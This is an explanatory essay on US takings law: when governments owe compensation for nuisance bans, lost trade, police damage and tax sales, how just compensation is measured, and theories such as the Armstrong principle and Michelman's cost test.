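Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing beer was legal there. Kansas then banned alcohol. The building had been worth $10,000 as a brewery and was worth at most $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that everyone owns property on the understanding that they will not use it to injure the community, so a law against a harmful use does not take their property.

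Paying owners to stop harmful activities would also encourage more harm. If a town paid a tannery to stop polluting the river, taxpayers would be giving it money to stop something it had no right to do, and other tanneries would have a reason to pollute the river too.

A legislature can describe almost any restriction as the prevention of harm. Under *Lucas*, if a restriction removes all economic use of an owner's land, the state can avoid paying only if its law already banned that use. Scalia's example was a nuclear power station found to sit on an earthquake fault, which the state could order its owner to remove without paying. A beach house is harder to call a nuisance when other houses already stand on the same beach. South Carolina's courts found no existing rule against building on Lucas's lots, and the state settled by buying the lots, which it then sold for building.

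### Customers who go elsewhere

In 1785 Massachusetts let a company build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 it chartered a second bridge a short walk away, which would become free once its builders had recovered their costs. The old bridge lost most of its traffic, and its owners argued that the state had broken its bargain with them and destroyed their property. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837). Chief Justice Roger Taney found that the charter did not promise the company the only bridge, and he refused to read such a promise into it. He warned that doing so would lead old turnpike companies to demand compensation for the passengers they had lost to the railways.

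Economists would add that a loss of trade differs from the loss of a house, because most of the lost income stays with other people, whereas the value of a wrecked house is destroyed. Suppose travellers paid the old bridge's owners $30,000 a year in tolls. When they cross the new bridge for free, the owners lose $30,000 a year, but the travellers keep that money, and people who could not afford the toll can now cross too.

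Chicago's taxi owners lost a similar case in 2016. Some had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for city permits, which fell in value when the city allowed Uber to operate under lighter rules. Judge Richard Posner held that a taxi permit includes no right to be free of competitors, just as a coffee shop's licence gives its owner no right to keep out a tea shop. The taxi owners had a stronger complaint than the coffee shop would, because the city had made the permits valuable by limiting their number for decades, but it had never promised to keep limiting them.

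### Jobs and expected income

When a city condemns a factory, it pays the owner for the land and the building but owes the workers nothing for the wages they would have earned there. Most American employers can dismiss their staff at any time, so the law doesn't treat future wages as the workers' property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a due process case, the Supreme Court held that a university teacher on a one-year contract had no property interest in being rehired because he had no legitimate claim of entitlement to the job. Wages that a worker has already earned are different, because the employer owes them as a debt.

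Businesses also bear some losses without compensation. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate. The Omnia company, which had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price, lost a large profit. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Thomas, a lawyer whose blog follows takings cases, reports that a federal appeals court more recently rejected a claim over the police response to a surge in crime because there is no property right to conduct a business.

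This reasoning is partly circular, since a job gets no protection because it is not property, and it is not property because the law does not protect it. The size of the loss doesn't matter, although a worker may need her wages more than the owner needs the site. The practical reason for the rule is the cost of governing, which worried Holmes in *Mahon*. Almost every law changes what somebody can expect to earn, so compensating people for lost earnings would make almost every law more expensive.

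The law can also stop recognising something as property. The clearest example in *Per Se Non-Takings* is the abolition of slavery. Congress paid slaveholders in the District of Columbia in 1862, but the Fourteenth Amendment later forbade the federal government and the states to pay any claim for the loss or emancipation of a slave. Slaveholders were owed nothing because they had never had a legitimate claim to own another person.

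### Cedars and apple trees

Sometimes the state has to choose between the property of two people who have done nothing wrong. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but spreads from them to apple trees, where it ruins the leaves and fruit. A Virginia law let the state entomologist order owners to cut down infected cedars within two miles of an orchard. When he ordered Miller to cut down his ornamental cedars, a court allowed Miller $100 for the cost of the work and let him keep the timber. It gave him nothing for the standing trees or for the fall in the value of his land.

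The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Justice Harlan Fiske Stone did not think it mattered whether the cedars were legally a nuisance. He reasoned that Virginia had to choose between cedars and apples, and that doing nothing would have meant choosing to let the orchards die. In his view, the state could reasonably prefer the crop that mattered more to the public.

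Suppose the cedars were worth $5,000 to Miller and the rust would have cost the orchard owners $100,000. Felling the trees leaves Virginians $95,000 better off in total, whoever bears the loss. But the orchard owners could have paid Miller $5,000 and still been $95,000 better off. Stone's argument explains why the state could sacrifice the cedars, but it does much less to explain why Miller should bear the loss. The best defence of leaving him uncompensated is that the rule is symmetrical, since if the state had let the cedars stand, the orchard owners would have received nothing either.

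Judges still rely on the case. The federal appeals judge Mark Bennett (2025) quoted it in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* to show that a government may destroy private property under its police power.

### Fire and war

In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), firefighters had destroyed a building to stop a fire from spreading, and the Supreme Court held that the owner could recover nothing. It was applying Massachusetts law, but later courts have used the case to interpret the Takings Clause. The Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil companies' terminals so that the enemy could not use them. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the army had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The Court upheld that refusal by seven votes to two. Justice William Douglas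 objected that the public should pay for property the government sacrifices to win a war, as it does for property the army requisitions.

These owners would probably have lost their property anyway. A house worth $300,000 would sell for about $15,000 once an approaching fire had a 95% chance of destroying it, so even a court that awarded full market value would award little. The argument fails when the property would otherwise have survived. In *Baker v. City of McKinney*, where police had wrecked a house to end a standoff, Justice Sonia Sotomayor (2024) described the destruction as "necessary, but not inevitable" and considered it an open question whether the older cases cover such a loss.

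A private person who damages someone else's property to save his own usually has to pay for the damage, even if he made the right choice.

### Vicki Baker's house

In July 2020, Vicki Baker had just retired to Montana, and her daughter, Deanna Cook, was getting Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, ready to sell. Wesley Little, who had once worked there as a handyman, came to the door with a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped. Cook had seen on Facebook that he was on the run. She let them in, pretended to know nothing, and said she had to go to the supermarket. Once outside, she phoned her mother, who called the police.

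Little eventually let the girl go, and she told the police that he was hiding in the attic with a gun and was high on methamphetamine. He told them he would not go back to prison and planned to shoot it out. Cook had given the officers a key, a garage door opener and the code to the back gate, according to Reason's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026). They fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open the front and garage doors with explosives, and flattened the fence with an armoured vehicle. By the time they got in, Little had killed himself.

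The damage came to about $50,000. The gas was so toxic that a hazardous materials team had to clean the house, and the explosions left Baker's dog blind and deaf. Her insurer refused to pay because home insurance generally excludes damage done by the government, and the city refused as well.

Baker never accused the police of doing anything wrong. She sued in 2021 under both the federal and Texas constitutions, and a jury valued her loss at $59,656.59, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026). She could collect only once, and she chose the federal award.

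In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed Baker's award. The judges rejected the city's argument that damage done under the police power is never a taking, but held that the government owes nothing when officers need to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker lost because she had always said that the officers' actions were necessary. The Texas Lawbook reported that the judges expressed sympathy. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in November 2024.

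She then asked the trial judge for an award under the Texas constitution instead, which requires payment when the government takes, damages or destroys property for public use. In 1980 the state's supreme court applied that requirement to a family whose home burned when Houston police tried to recapture three escaped convicts. A Texas city can still argue great public necessity as a defense, but the court had in mind disasters such as war, riot or pestilence. On 22 May 2026, almost six years after the standoff, the Fifth Circuit upheld Baker's Texas award of $59,656.59, the jury's valuation of a loss for which she could recover nothing under the federal Constitution.

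### The courts disagree about why owners lose

Several other federal appeals courts have considered police damage, and the owners lost each time. The courts disagree about the reason.

The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, has the broadest rule against compensation. It applies the Takings Clause only when the government uses its power of eminent domain, so police damage never qualifies. The Tenth Circuit, in Denver, used much the same reasoning in the case of the Lech family of Colorado, whose home police had wrecked while trying to force out an armed man suspected of shoplifting. The family had to demolish the $580,000 house, and the city gave them $5,000, according to Reason's *A SWAT Team Blew Up This Family's House While Chasing a Shoplifter* (2020).

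The Ninth Circuit has joined the Fifth in excusing only damage that was necessary for public safety. The Sixth relies on an old privilege that lets officers enter a house by reasonable force to make a lawful arrest. The court reasons that the owner never had a right to keep them out, so they took nothing from her. The Fourth rejected any blanket exemption for the police power in a case about beekeepers whose bees died when a county sprayed for mosquitoes, but the beekeepers still lost because nobody had intended or foreseen the deaths. The Federal Circuit has been so unclear that Sotomayor counted it among the courts with a broad exemption and Bennett counted it among those without one. State courts are free to be more generous, and Georgia's supreme court rejected a blanket exemption in September 2026, as *SWAT takings* reports on Thomas's blog.

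Buehler (2026) reported that on 19 October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear two cases that would have let it settle the matter. Amy Hadley of South Bend, Indiana, and Carlos Pena of Los Angeles had brought the cases.

In June 2022 police fired 30 tear gas canisters into Hadley's home and ransacked it while searching for a fugitive who had never been there. They had wrongly linked his internet use to her address. Hadley put the damage at $16,000 or more, and insurance covered only part of it, according to Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026). The Seventh Circuit rejected her claim under its blanket rule against such claims. She might have had a better chance in the Fifth or Ninth Circuit, where the city would have had to show that the damage was necessary.

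In August 2022 an armed fugitive threw Pena out of his print shop and barricaded himself inside. After a thirteen-hour standoff, officers fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof and windows, then found the man had escaped. Pena claimed more than $60,000. The officers had thought the city would pay him, according to The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Reject Police Militarization?*. The Ninth Circuit held that the Takings Clause does not cover destruction that public safety requires. It did not decide whether a broader exemption exists, and noted that states and cities may still choose to pay.

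The Supreme Court expresses no view on a case when it declines to hear it, although WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026) reported its refusal to hear the South Bend case as agreement with the lower court. The justices accept fewer than 1% of petitions, and four of the nine must vote to accept one, as Reason's *The Occasional Left-Right Sotomayor-Gorsuch Alliance on Liberty-Related Cert. Opinions* (2026) explains. Hadley's lawyers say her claim will now go ahead in Indiana's courts.

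On the same day, the Court declined to hear the case of two drivers whose cars Chicago had seized over unpaid parking tickets. The city sold Ryan O'Donnell's car as scrap for $273 because he owed $524. The Seventh Circuit treated this as an exercise of the police power too, so its rule covers debt collection as well as armed standoffs. Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the scheme seemed designed to collect debts rather than protect the public, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*. She agreed that the lower courts should consider the question further, but urged them to define any exemption narrowly and explain where it comes from.

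### Do the exceptions defeat the clause?

The Takings Clause makes governments pay for lawful and useful acts, so it seems strange to excuse them from paying on those same grounds. Sotomayor observed that McKinney would undoubtedly have owed Baker compensation if it had razed her house to build a park. It destroyed the house to protect the neighbourhood instead, and under the Fifth Circuit's ruling she alone had to pay for that protection. As one federal court has pointed out, owners also benefit when the police enforce the criminal law, but Baker's neighbours received the same protection without damage to their homes.

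*Uncompensated Takings* defends compensation against scholars who want to abolish it and leave owners to insure themselves. It points out that the possibility of private insurance would justify defining takings as narrowly as possible only if those scholars were right. Baker and Pena could not rely on insurance anyway, because both their insurers refused to pay.

The article argues that a community that takes someone's property owes something to that person in particular, but that this duty does not extend to every cost of a change in the law. If that is right, the rules on lost trade and lost jobs are easier to defend than the rule on wrecked houses.

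The main reply is that people who handle emergencies should not hesitate over the cost. Pennsylvania's supreme court illustrated this in 1788 with a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666. The Lord Mayor would not have forty wooden houses pulled down because he feared the owners would sue him for trespass, and half the city burned.

However, the mayor was afraid of having to pay personally, whereas a takings claim is against the city and the officer pays nothing. A police chief may still hesitate out of concern for the budget. But Texas cities have faced such claims since 1980, and this evidently did not stop McKinney's officers from using explosives. The reply would be more convincing with evidence that Texas police hesitate more than police elsewhere. It also doesn't apply to cases like O'Donnell's, where nobody was in a hurry.

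The table shows what the federal Takings Clause currently requires for each kind of loss.

| Loss | Must the government pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost when the state stops a nuisance | No | The owner never had a right to cause the harm |
| Trade lost to a competitor that the state licensed | No, unless the state promised a monopoly | Nobody owns their customers |
| A job or expected wages | No | The law does not treat them as property |
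| Trees felled to save a more valuable crop | No | The state had to sacrifice one or the other |
| Property destroyed ahead of a fire or an invading army | No | It was necessary, and the owner would probably have lost the property anyway |
| Damage by police pursuing a suspect | Not in any of the federal appeals described above; Texas pays under its own constitution | Courts disagree: the police power, necessity, or the privilege to enter and arrest |
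| Money taken in tax | No | Courts do not apply the clause to taxation |

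## How is just compensation measured, and what does it leave out?

When the Constitution requires payment, the usual measure is fair market value. The law professor Thomas Merrill points out that this price is always imputed, because it assumes a willing seller and the owner of condemned property is not one. Appraisers estimate it from voluntary sales of similar property. Fair market value leaves out several losses that matter to owners, and many owners are paid even less than that.

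### How appraisers reach a price

An appraiser first identifies the land's highest and best use, meaning the most profitable use that the law, the site and the market would reasonably allow. A cornfield beside a growing town may be worth $5,000 an acre as a farm and $40,000 an acre as building plots. If the town was likely to rezone it, the government has to pay close to the higher price, even though the owner only grew corn there.

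Merrill describes four methods of estimating what a condemned property is worth. The most common is to take recent sales of similar property and adjust for the differences. If the house next door sold for $215,000 but has a garage worth $15,000 that the condemned house lacks, the condemned house is worth about $200,000. An appraiser can also update the price from the last time the same house was sold. If the house is rented and brings in $12,000 a year after expenses, and investors in similar houses expect a 6% return, the appraiser can divide $12,000 by 0.06, which again gives $200,000. For an unusual building such as a church, the appraiser may take the cost of rebuilding, subtract something for wear, and add the price of the land.

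These methods rarely agree so closely. Each side hires its own appraiser, who chooses which sales to compare and how much to adjust their prices. In Marini's case, the state's expert estimated barely half of what the commissioners awarded.

Merrill notes that every method relies on voluntary trade. He suggests that the Takings Clause therefore can't protect things that nobody buys and sells, such as the wind blowing across a field, however useful they are.

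### The losses that market value excludes

Market value does not include the owner's attachment to her home. A widow who has lived in a house for forty years would receive the same amount as an investor who bought it last month. The Supreme Court said in 1949 that such losses, like losses caused by regulation, are part of the "burden of common citizenship".

Just compensation also usually leaves out business goodwill, the value of a firm's reputation and regular customers. A café owner who has to move, for example, may lose the commuters who walked past the old address. In a 1925 case, the government took the land of a Maryland family who grew and canned a special kind of corn and could not restart the business elsewhere. The government owed them for the land but not for the business. Goodwill can be compensated when the government takes over the business itself, as when the army ran an Omaha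 laundry for more than three years during the Second World War. Some states, including California, also pay for lost goodwill by statute.

The Constitution does not require the government to pay for moving, lawyers or appraisers. A 1970 federal statute covers moving costs when a project has federal money, and it can help displaced homeowners buy a comparable home. Whether owners recover their legal costs depends mostly on state law.

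Finally, the owner gets no share of the gain from the project. Suppose a new reservoir will turn farmland worth $5,000 an acre into shoreline worth $50,000. An owner whose land the state condemns for the project receives $5,000 an acre, while her neighbour just outside the boundary keeps the whole increase. The rule can also help owners, because the state must ignore any fall in value that its own plans cause. If buyers avoid a street that the state plans to demolish, the state must pay what the houses would have been worth without the plan.

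### An owner who would not have sold

Suppose a woman's house has a market value of $200,000, but she would not sell it for less than $260,000, because moving would cost her $12,000 and she would want another $48,000 to give up her garden and live further from her sister. The state condemns the house and pays her $200,000, which leaves her $60,000 worse off. If she also spends $10,000 on a lawyer who fails to raise the award, she loses $70,000.

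Her loss also affects whether the state should build the road. The table shows two roads and their value to taxpayers, excluding the cost of construction.

| Value of the road to taxpayers | Taxpayers' gain after paying $200,000 | Owner's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | +$100,000 | −$60,000 | +$40,000 |
| $230,000 | +$30,000 | −$60,000 | −$30,000 |

The first road is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because taxpayers could compensate her for the rest of her loss and still be better off. The second is not, but a government that pays only market value would still consider it a good investment. If the state had to pay $260,000, it would see that the second road costs more than it is worth.

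Courts don't base compensation on what owners say their homes are worth to them, because nobody can check those claims. An owner who would sell for $205,000 could claim $260,000, and a jury would have trouble distinguishing her from an owner who really wouldn't sell for less than that. Market value costs less to determine and is more predictable, but the owners it undercompensates most are those strongly attached to their homes.

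### A home lost over $2,242

Homeowners can get much less than market value when a government sells their home to collect unpaid tax. Until 2023, some governments kept everything the sale brought in. Geraldine Tyler, who was in her nineties, owed about $15,000 on a Minneapolis apartment, most of it interest and penalties. Hennepin County sold the apartment for $40,000 and kept the $25,000 left after her debt. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the county could collect the debt but had taken Tyler's property by keeping the rest. The decision did not settle what a county owes when it sells a home for less than the home is worth.

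That question came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026). Scott Pung had bought a house in central Michigan for his family in 1991. Michigan taxes a main home at a lower rate than a second home. In 2010 the local assessor denied the family the lower rate because she wrongly believed they had to file a new affidavit. A tax tribunal ruled for the family, but the assessor then charged the additional tax again for 2012, after the original bill had gone out. With interest and penalties it came to $2,241.93. The family considered this tax unlawful too and paid only the original bill.

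The county foreclosed. A trial court blocked the foreclosure because the county should have known that the family hadn't received its notices, but an appeals court let it go ahead. The county then auctioned the house for $76,008, although it had assessed the house at $194,400 for tax purposes. The buyer resold it within eighteen months for $195,000. The county kept all the proceeds until a federal court ordered it to return the surplus of $73,766.07.

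The family's estate argued that just compensation meant the market value minus the debt, or about $192,000. On 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that compensation after a tax sale starts from the auction price, as long as the sale was fair by the historical standards for such sales. The house's higher market value therefore did not by itself entitle the family to the other $118,000.

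Alito relied first on history. For centuries, English and American governments have sold land to collect taxes, and the laws he cited required them to return only the surplus. He also thought that owners can usually avoid a tax sale by borrowing against the house or selling it themselves, while someone whose land is in the path of a highway cannot avoid a taking that way.

His practical argument was that paying market value could make tax sales impossible. He imagined that a house worth $100,000, whose owner owes $20,000 in tax, sells at auction for $60,000. Under the Court's rule, the government keeps $20,000 and gives the owner $40,000. Under the family's rule, it would have to pay her $80,000, which is $20,000 more than the sale raised, and other taxpayers might have to make up the difference.

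In *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, law professor Ilya Somin (2026) argues that the decision measures compensation by what the government gained rather than by what the owner lost. He also says that none of the precedents Justice Alito cites addressed whether market value is required. This seems right about the older tax cases as Alito describes them, in which owners recovered a surplus that the government had kept. The most explicit precedent Alito cites did reject market value for foreclosed property, but it interpreted the Bankruptcy Code rather than the Takings Clause.

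Alito's practical argument is stronger, although it assumes that the government will keep selling homes cheaply. Nearly all of the $118,000 that the Pungs lost went to the buyer rather than to other taxpayers. The buyer paid $76,008 for the house and could soon resell it for $195,000. A county that used an estate agent might collect the same tax and leave more for the owner. Alito replied that the county would then have to wait for its money and look after empty houses. He noted that a state may choose such a system, but refused to impose one on every state.

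The claim that owners can avoid a sale does not fit the Pungs well. Alito said they had years to pay, and they could have borrowed $2,242 against a $194,400 house. But they believed they did not owe the money, and they said the notices reached them only after the deadline.

### What the Pungs can still argue

Justice Clarence Thomas, in an opinion that Justice Gorsuch joined almost entirely, agreed that an auction surplus can be just compensation but gave a preliminary view that it was not enough in this case. He described two historical limits on tax sales. Officials had to try to sell the owner's movable goods before her land, and they could sell only as much land as the debt required. If they took too much, the owner could sue for market value. Isabella County took the whole house without first trying to sell movable goods. Thomas warned that under the county's theory, a government could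 sell a $400,000 home for $1,000 to collect a $1,000 debt and owe the family nothing.

The Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back to the Sixth Circuit, which may consider whether the county's procedure was unfair, provided the family properly raised that argument in the lower courts. Both sides appeared to agree that a sham sale might violate the Constitution. Sotomayor stressed in a concurrence that the Court had not defined a fair auction. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects future cases to focus on issues like notice and bidding procedures. The Pungs may still recover more than the surplus, but only if they win on these narrower grounds.

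The decision does not change what a state owes when it condemns a house for a road. The blog Inverse Condemnation (2026), written by one of the family's lawyers, emphasises this limit. The gap between the two rules is especially wide in Michigan, where the state constitution requires at least 125% of market value when the government condemns a person's main home. If Isabella County had condemned the Pungs' house for a road, and a court had accepted that it was their main home, the county would have owed them at least $243,000.

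### Who pays the owner's lawyer?

An owner who receives full market value can still end up with less than her property was worth after paying her lawyer. The Supreme Court heard arguments about this on 9 November 2026 in *Hoffmann v. WBI Energy Transmission*. A pipeline company wanted to build about 12 miles of pipe through McKenzie County, North Dakota, and several ranchers refused its terms. The company then condemned the land, a power Congress gives to holders of federal gas certificates. *The Supreme Court could soon let pipeline giants steal land*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, claims that the company first offered roughly half of market value.

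According to McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court to Resolve Case Over Compensation Rules*, the company and the ranchers agreed on the price of the land after three years of litigation, but not on who should pay the ranchers' legal costs. North Dakota law treats those costs as part of just compensation. The trial court followed state law and ordered the company to pay $383,375 (Mealey's, *8th Circuit Vacates Attorney Fee Award To Property Owners In Condemnation Suit*, 2025). The Eighth Circuit threw out the award, reasoning that the company had the federal government's power to take land and therefore owed only what the federal government would owe, which under the Fifth Amendment does not include legal fees. Four other federal appeals courts have applied state law in similar cases.

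The Supreme Court has to decide whether federal or state law sets the payment, which the Natural Gas Act doesn't specify. The ranchers' lawyer, Robert McNamara, argued that Congress had therefore left state law in place, and that a private company does not share the federal government's immunity from state law. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) supports the company's view of the law. Roberts told McNamara that he did not understand why this was not an easy case. Reason's *Supreme Court seems skeptical of property owners in natural gas pipeline case* (2026) reports that he thought it more efficient for a private developer to get the land on the same terms as the government. Most of the justices seemed to favour the company, but the Court had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

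Whether the company must pay an owner's legal costs matters even to owners who never go to court. Suppose a company offers $20,000 for an easement worth $40,000, and a lawyer and appraiser would cost the owner $25,000. If she fights and wins, she keeps only $15,000, so she is better off accepting the low offer. If the company has to pay her costs, she can refuse the offer and keep the full $40,000. A company that knows owners cannot afford to fight has less reason to make a fair offer. The argument against making companies pay is that owners spend more freely when someone else pays their lawyers, and that pipeline companies will pass at least some of the cost on to their customers.

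### What owners actually receive

Studies of what governments pay also suggest that owners of cheaper property do worse. In *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (1976), the economist Patricia Munch examined several hundred parcels that Chicago acquired for urban renewal in the 1960s. She used private sales to estimate what each parcel would have sold for, and compared those estimates with what the city paid. Owners of expensive parcels tended to receive more than market value, while owners of cheap parcels tended to receive less.

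Munch attributed this to the cost of litigation. A good lawyer or appraiser costs about as much for a small house as for a large one, so it pays to hire one only when enough money is at stake. Raising an award by 20% is worth $2,000 to the owner of a $10,000 house and $20,000 to the owner of a $100,000 building. The city's lawyers know this and can make low offers to people who are unlikely to sue.

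*An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (2010), by the law professor Yun-chien Chang, compares what New York City paid owners who settled between 1990 and 2002 with the estimated market value of their properties. Chang estimated market values with a hedonic regression, a statistical model that predicts a property's price from characteristics such as size, age and location. More than half of the owners received less than the estimate, and about 40% received more. Many payments were far above or below the estimate.

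Some of this scatter probably comes from the estimates. A regression based on public records can't account for a leaking roof or a new kitchen, so it can make a fair price look unfair. Munch's result is harder to explain this way, because she found that errors favoured the owners of expensive property. Both studies are old and cover one city each, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments underpay today. But they give reason to doubt that owners reliably receive even the market value they are legally owed.

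### Paying more than market value

Some legislatures add a fixed percentage to make up for what market value leaves out. Michigan's voters approved the 125% rule in 2006, the year after *Kelo*. The woman who would not sell for less than $260,000 would receive $250,000 in Michigan, which covers most of her loss. But a neighbour who would have sold an identical house for $205,000 would also receive $250,000, a profit of $45,000. A flat percentage is easy to administer because it ignores how attached each owner is, but this also makes it too high for some and too low for others. Missouri tries to be more precise by paying 150% for property held by the same family for at least fifty years.

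India's land acquisition act of 2013 goes much further. It multiplies the market value of rural land by a factor of between one and two, depending on distance from a town. It then doubles the result by adding a *solatium*, a payment for the distress of a forced sale. Owners receive about twice the market value in cities and up to four times in the countryside. The multiples are this large partly because buyers and sellers often record a falsely low price to avoid tax, so official records understate what land is worth.

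The Indian act also covers losses that American law does not. Tenants and farm labourers who depended on the land for their living can qualify for help, even though they never owned it. If the new owner resells the land undeveloped within five years, the original owners receive 40% of the rise in value. These rules make projects more expensive, so some will not go ahead. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the abandoned projects would have been worth more than the losses they would have caused.

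A dispute in West Bengal shows why the official price may not be enough. In 2006 the state government acquired about 1,000 acres at Singur for a car factory, and roughly a third of the owners refused its money. *Land Acquisition and Compensation in Singur* (2013), a study by the economist Maitreesh Ghatak and colleagues based on a survey of households there, found that the offers were close to market value on average, but that land records didn't distinguish good plots from poor ones. Owners whose plots were worth more than the records showed were more likely to refuse. Protests eventually drove the factory to another state.

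### Money for something else

A larger payment may not give people back what they lost. In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. One gives people new means to pursue the same ends, as when someone who has lost her sight receives a guide dog. The other offers different satisfactions meant to leave them as happy overall as they were, as when a bereaved person receives a cruise. Goodin thinks the first kind is better because people build their lives around particular ends and may not think a pleasant substitute makes up for losing them.

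Market value does the first job well for an investor, who can buy another building that earns the same rent. It does less for the woman in the example, who can buy a similar house with her $200,000 but may not find one near her sister. If no house is for sale there, the extra $50,000 that Michigan adds can only pay for other things she enjoys. She may end up as happy as before, but she will still see less of her sister.

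In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to require the first kind of compensation. The federal government had condemned three summer camps that a Lutheran church ran beside the Delaware River, and the church asked for about $5.8 million, which it said it would need to build equivalent camps elsewhere. The cost was that high partly because new camps had to meet regulations from which the old ones were exempt. The Court held that the church was entitled only to market value, which a jury had put at $740,000. It worried that the church might take the larger sum and never build the camps.

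## Why should the public, not the owner, bear the loss?

American lawyers usually answer this question by citing *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a U.S. Supreme Court case about unfinished navy boats. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Takings Clause stops the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that, in fairness and justice, the whole public should bear. Lawyers call this the Armstrong principle. It does not specify which burdens belong to the public, and scholars have proposed several ways to decide.

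### Ten unfinished boats

The Rice Shipbuilding Corporation agreed to build 11 personnel boats for the navy, using materials that suppliers delivered before they were paid. Under Maine law, unpaid suppliers have a lien on the ship, which lets them seize it to recover what they are owed. When Rice defaulted, the government used a clause in its contract to take ownership of ten hulls and the unused materials, and moved them to naval shipyards in other states. The liens remained valid, but nobody can enforce a lien against federal property, so the suppliers could no longer collect.

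The government argued that the liens had been worthless because it had a prior claim on the boats for the roughly $141,000 it had advanced to Rice. But Rice had spent about $198,000. If the boats could have been sold for that much, about $57,000 would have been left for the suppliers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and told the lower court to work out their value.

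Black reasoned that the transfer had wiped out property the suppliers had owned, and that the government had gained directly from their loss. No private buyer could have removed the liens that way. Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose grandfather of the same name wrote *Mugler*, dissented with two colleagues. He agreed that the liens were property, but thought the government could destroy their value without taking them.

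*Uncompensated Takings* says Black's principle could mean the suppliers deserved payment either because they had lost more than other citizens or because the public had imposed the loss for its own benefit. It argues for the second reading, since Black stressed the government's gain and never compared the suppliers with anyone else.

Equal treatment alone would be a poor guide for deciding whom to compensate. In *Singled Out*, Pappas (2016) imagines David, who owns the only lot in his neighbourhood where the law forbids building a house. David has an obvious complaint, but so does the only household on a street with a bus stop outside its window. Merrill, quoted in the article, objected that equal treatment cannot explain why courts compensate some unequal burdens and not others.

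The public-benefit argument for compensation needs a limit too, because a minimum wage also makes some people pay for a benefit to others. The article therefore separates losses that produce the benefit from losses that are a side effect. A town can't have a park without the land, but a new expressway would work just as well if motels on the old road kept their guests. This distinction suggests that Virginia should have paid Miller, whose cedars it felled to save the orchards. Conscription is harder to fit in, because the conscripts' service produces the larger army, yet the Takings Clause gives them nothing. The article attributes this to the clause covering only property, but does not try to explain why property deserves more protection than a year of someone's life.

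Courts haven't adopted a single theory. In *Justifying Regulatory Takings*, Singer (2023) describes the *Penn Central* factors as the Court's method of deciding when a law violates the Armstrong principle, and considers the results more defensible than critics claim.

### Michelman's calculation

In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the law professor Frank Michelman proposed a test based on costs. The case law looked arbitrary to him. The government had to pay if military jets flew low over someone's land, but it might owe nothing if they caused the same misery from just outside the boundary. He thought judges had concentrated on finding rules they could apply and neglected the reasons for compensating anyone.

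His test uses three quantities.

- **Efficiency gain (E)** is the most that the winners would pay to have the project, minus the least that the losers would accept to agree to it. A project with a positive E is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement.
- **Settlement costs (S)** are the time, effort and resources it takes to identify, value and pay the losers. They include the cost of handling similar claims that officials can't easily tell apart. The payment itself does not count, because the owner gains what the taxpayers lose.
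- **Demoralization costs (D)** are the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel because nobody has offered compensation, plus the production that society loses when they, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.

A government that goes ahead with a project incurs S if it pays compensation and D if it doesn't. Michelman's rule is to choose whichever is lower, and to abandon the project if both exceed E. E is $40 million in each of the three invented projects below.

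| Project | S | D | Net gain if the government pays (E − S) | Net gain if it does not (E − D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A road across two hundred farms | $15m | $25m | $25m | $15m | Build and pay |
| New traffic rules that cost thousands of shops a little trade | $50m | $5m | −$10m | $35m | Go ahead without paying |
| An airport that makes many homes miserable to live in | $50m | $45m | −$10m | −$5m | Do not build |

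Michelman would reject the airport even though it would be worth $40 million more to the winners than it costs the losers, because either compensating the losers or leaving them uncompensated would use up the whole gain. In the road example, whether the government should pay depends on the cost of administering compensation. If valuing the farms cost $30 million instead of $15 million, the government should not pay under Michelman's test, although the farmers would have lost just as much.

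Demoralization is the hardest of the three to measure. Michelman rejected asking claimants, because they may not know how demoralized they will be and have a reason to exaggerate. Officials would instead have to estimate how ordinary people would react. He also had to explain why losing a house to the government should discourage people more than losing one to an earthquake. He argued that earthquakes are random, so people can insure against them and stop thinking about them. But a majority that has exploited someone once may do it again, so people stay on edge and spend effort protecting themselves.

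He drew on Jeremy Bentham's view that property is an expectation, and that few people would work or save without some assurance of keeping the results. But he offered no evidence that people react to government and to nature in this way. He said only that any defence of current practice based on its consequences seems to assume it.

Under the test, the case for payment is stronger when a loss is large, unusual and easy to measure, or when the project is of doubtful value. It is weaker when many people bear similar losses, when the rule also benefits the people it burdens ("reciprocity of advantage"), or when the losers had enough influence to get something else in return.

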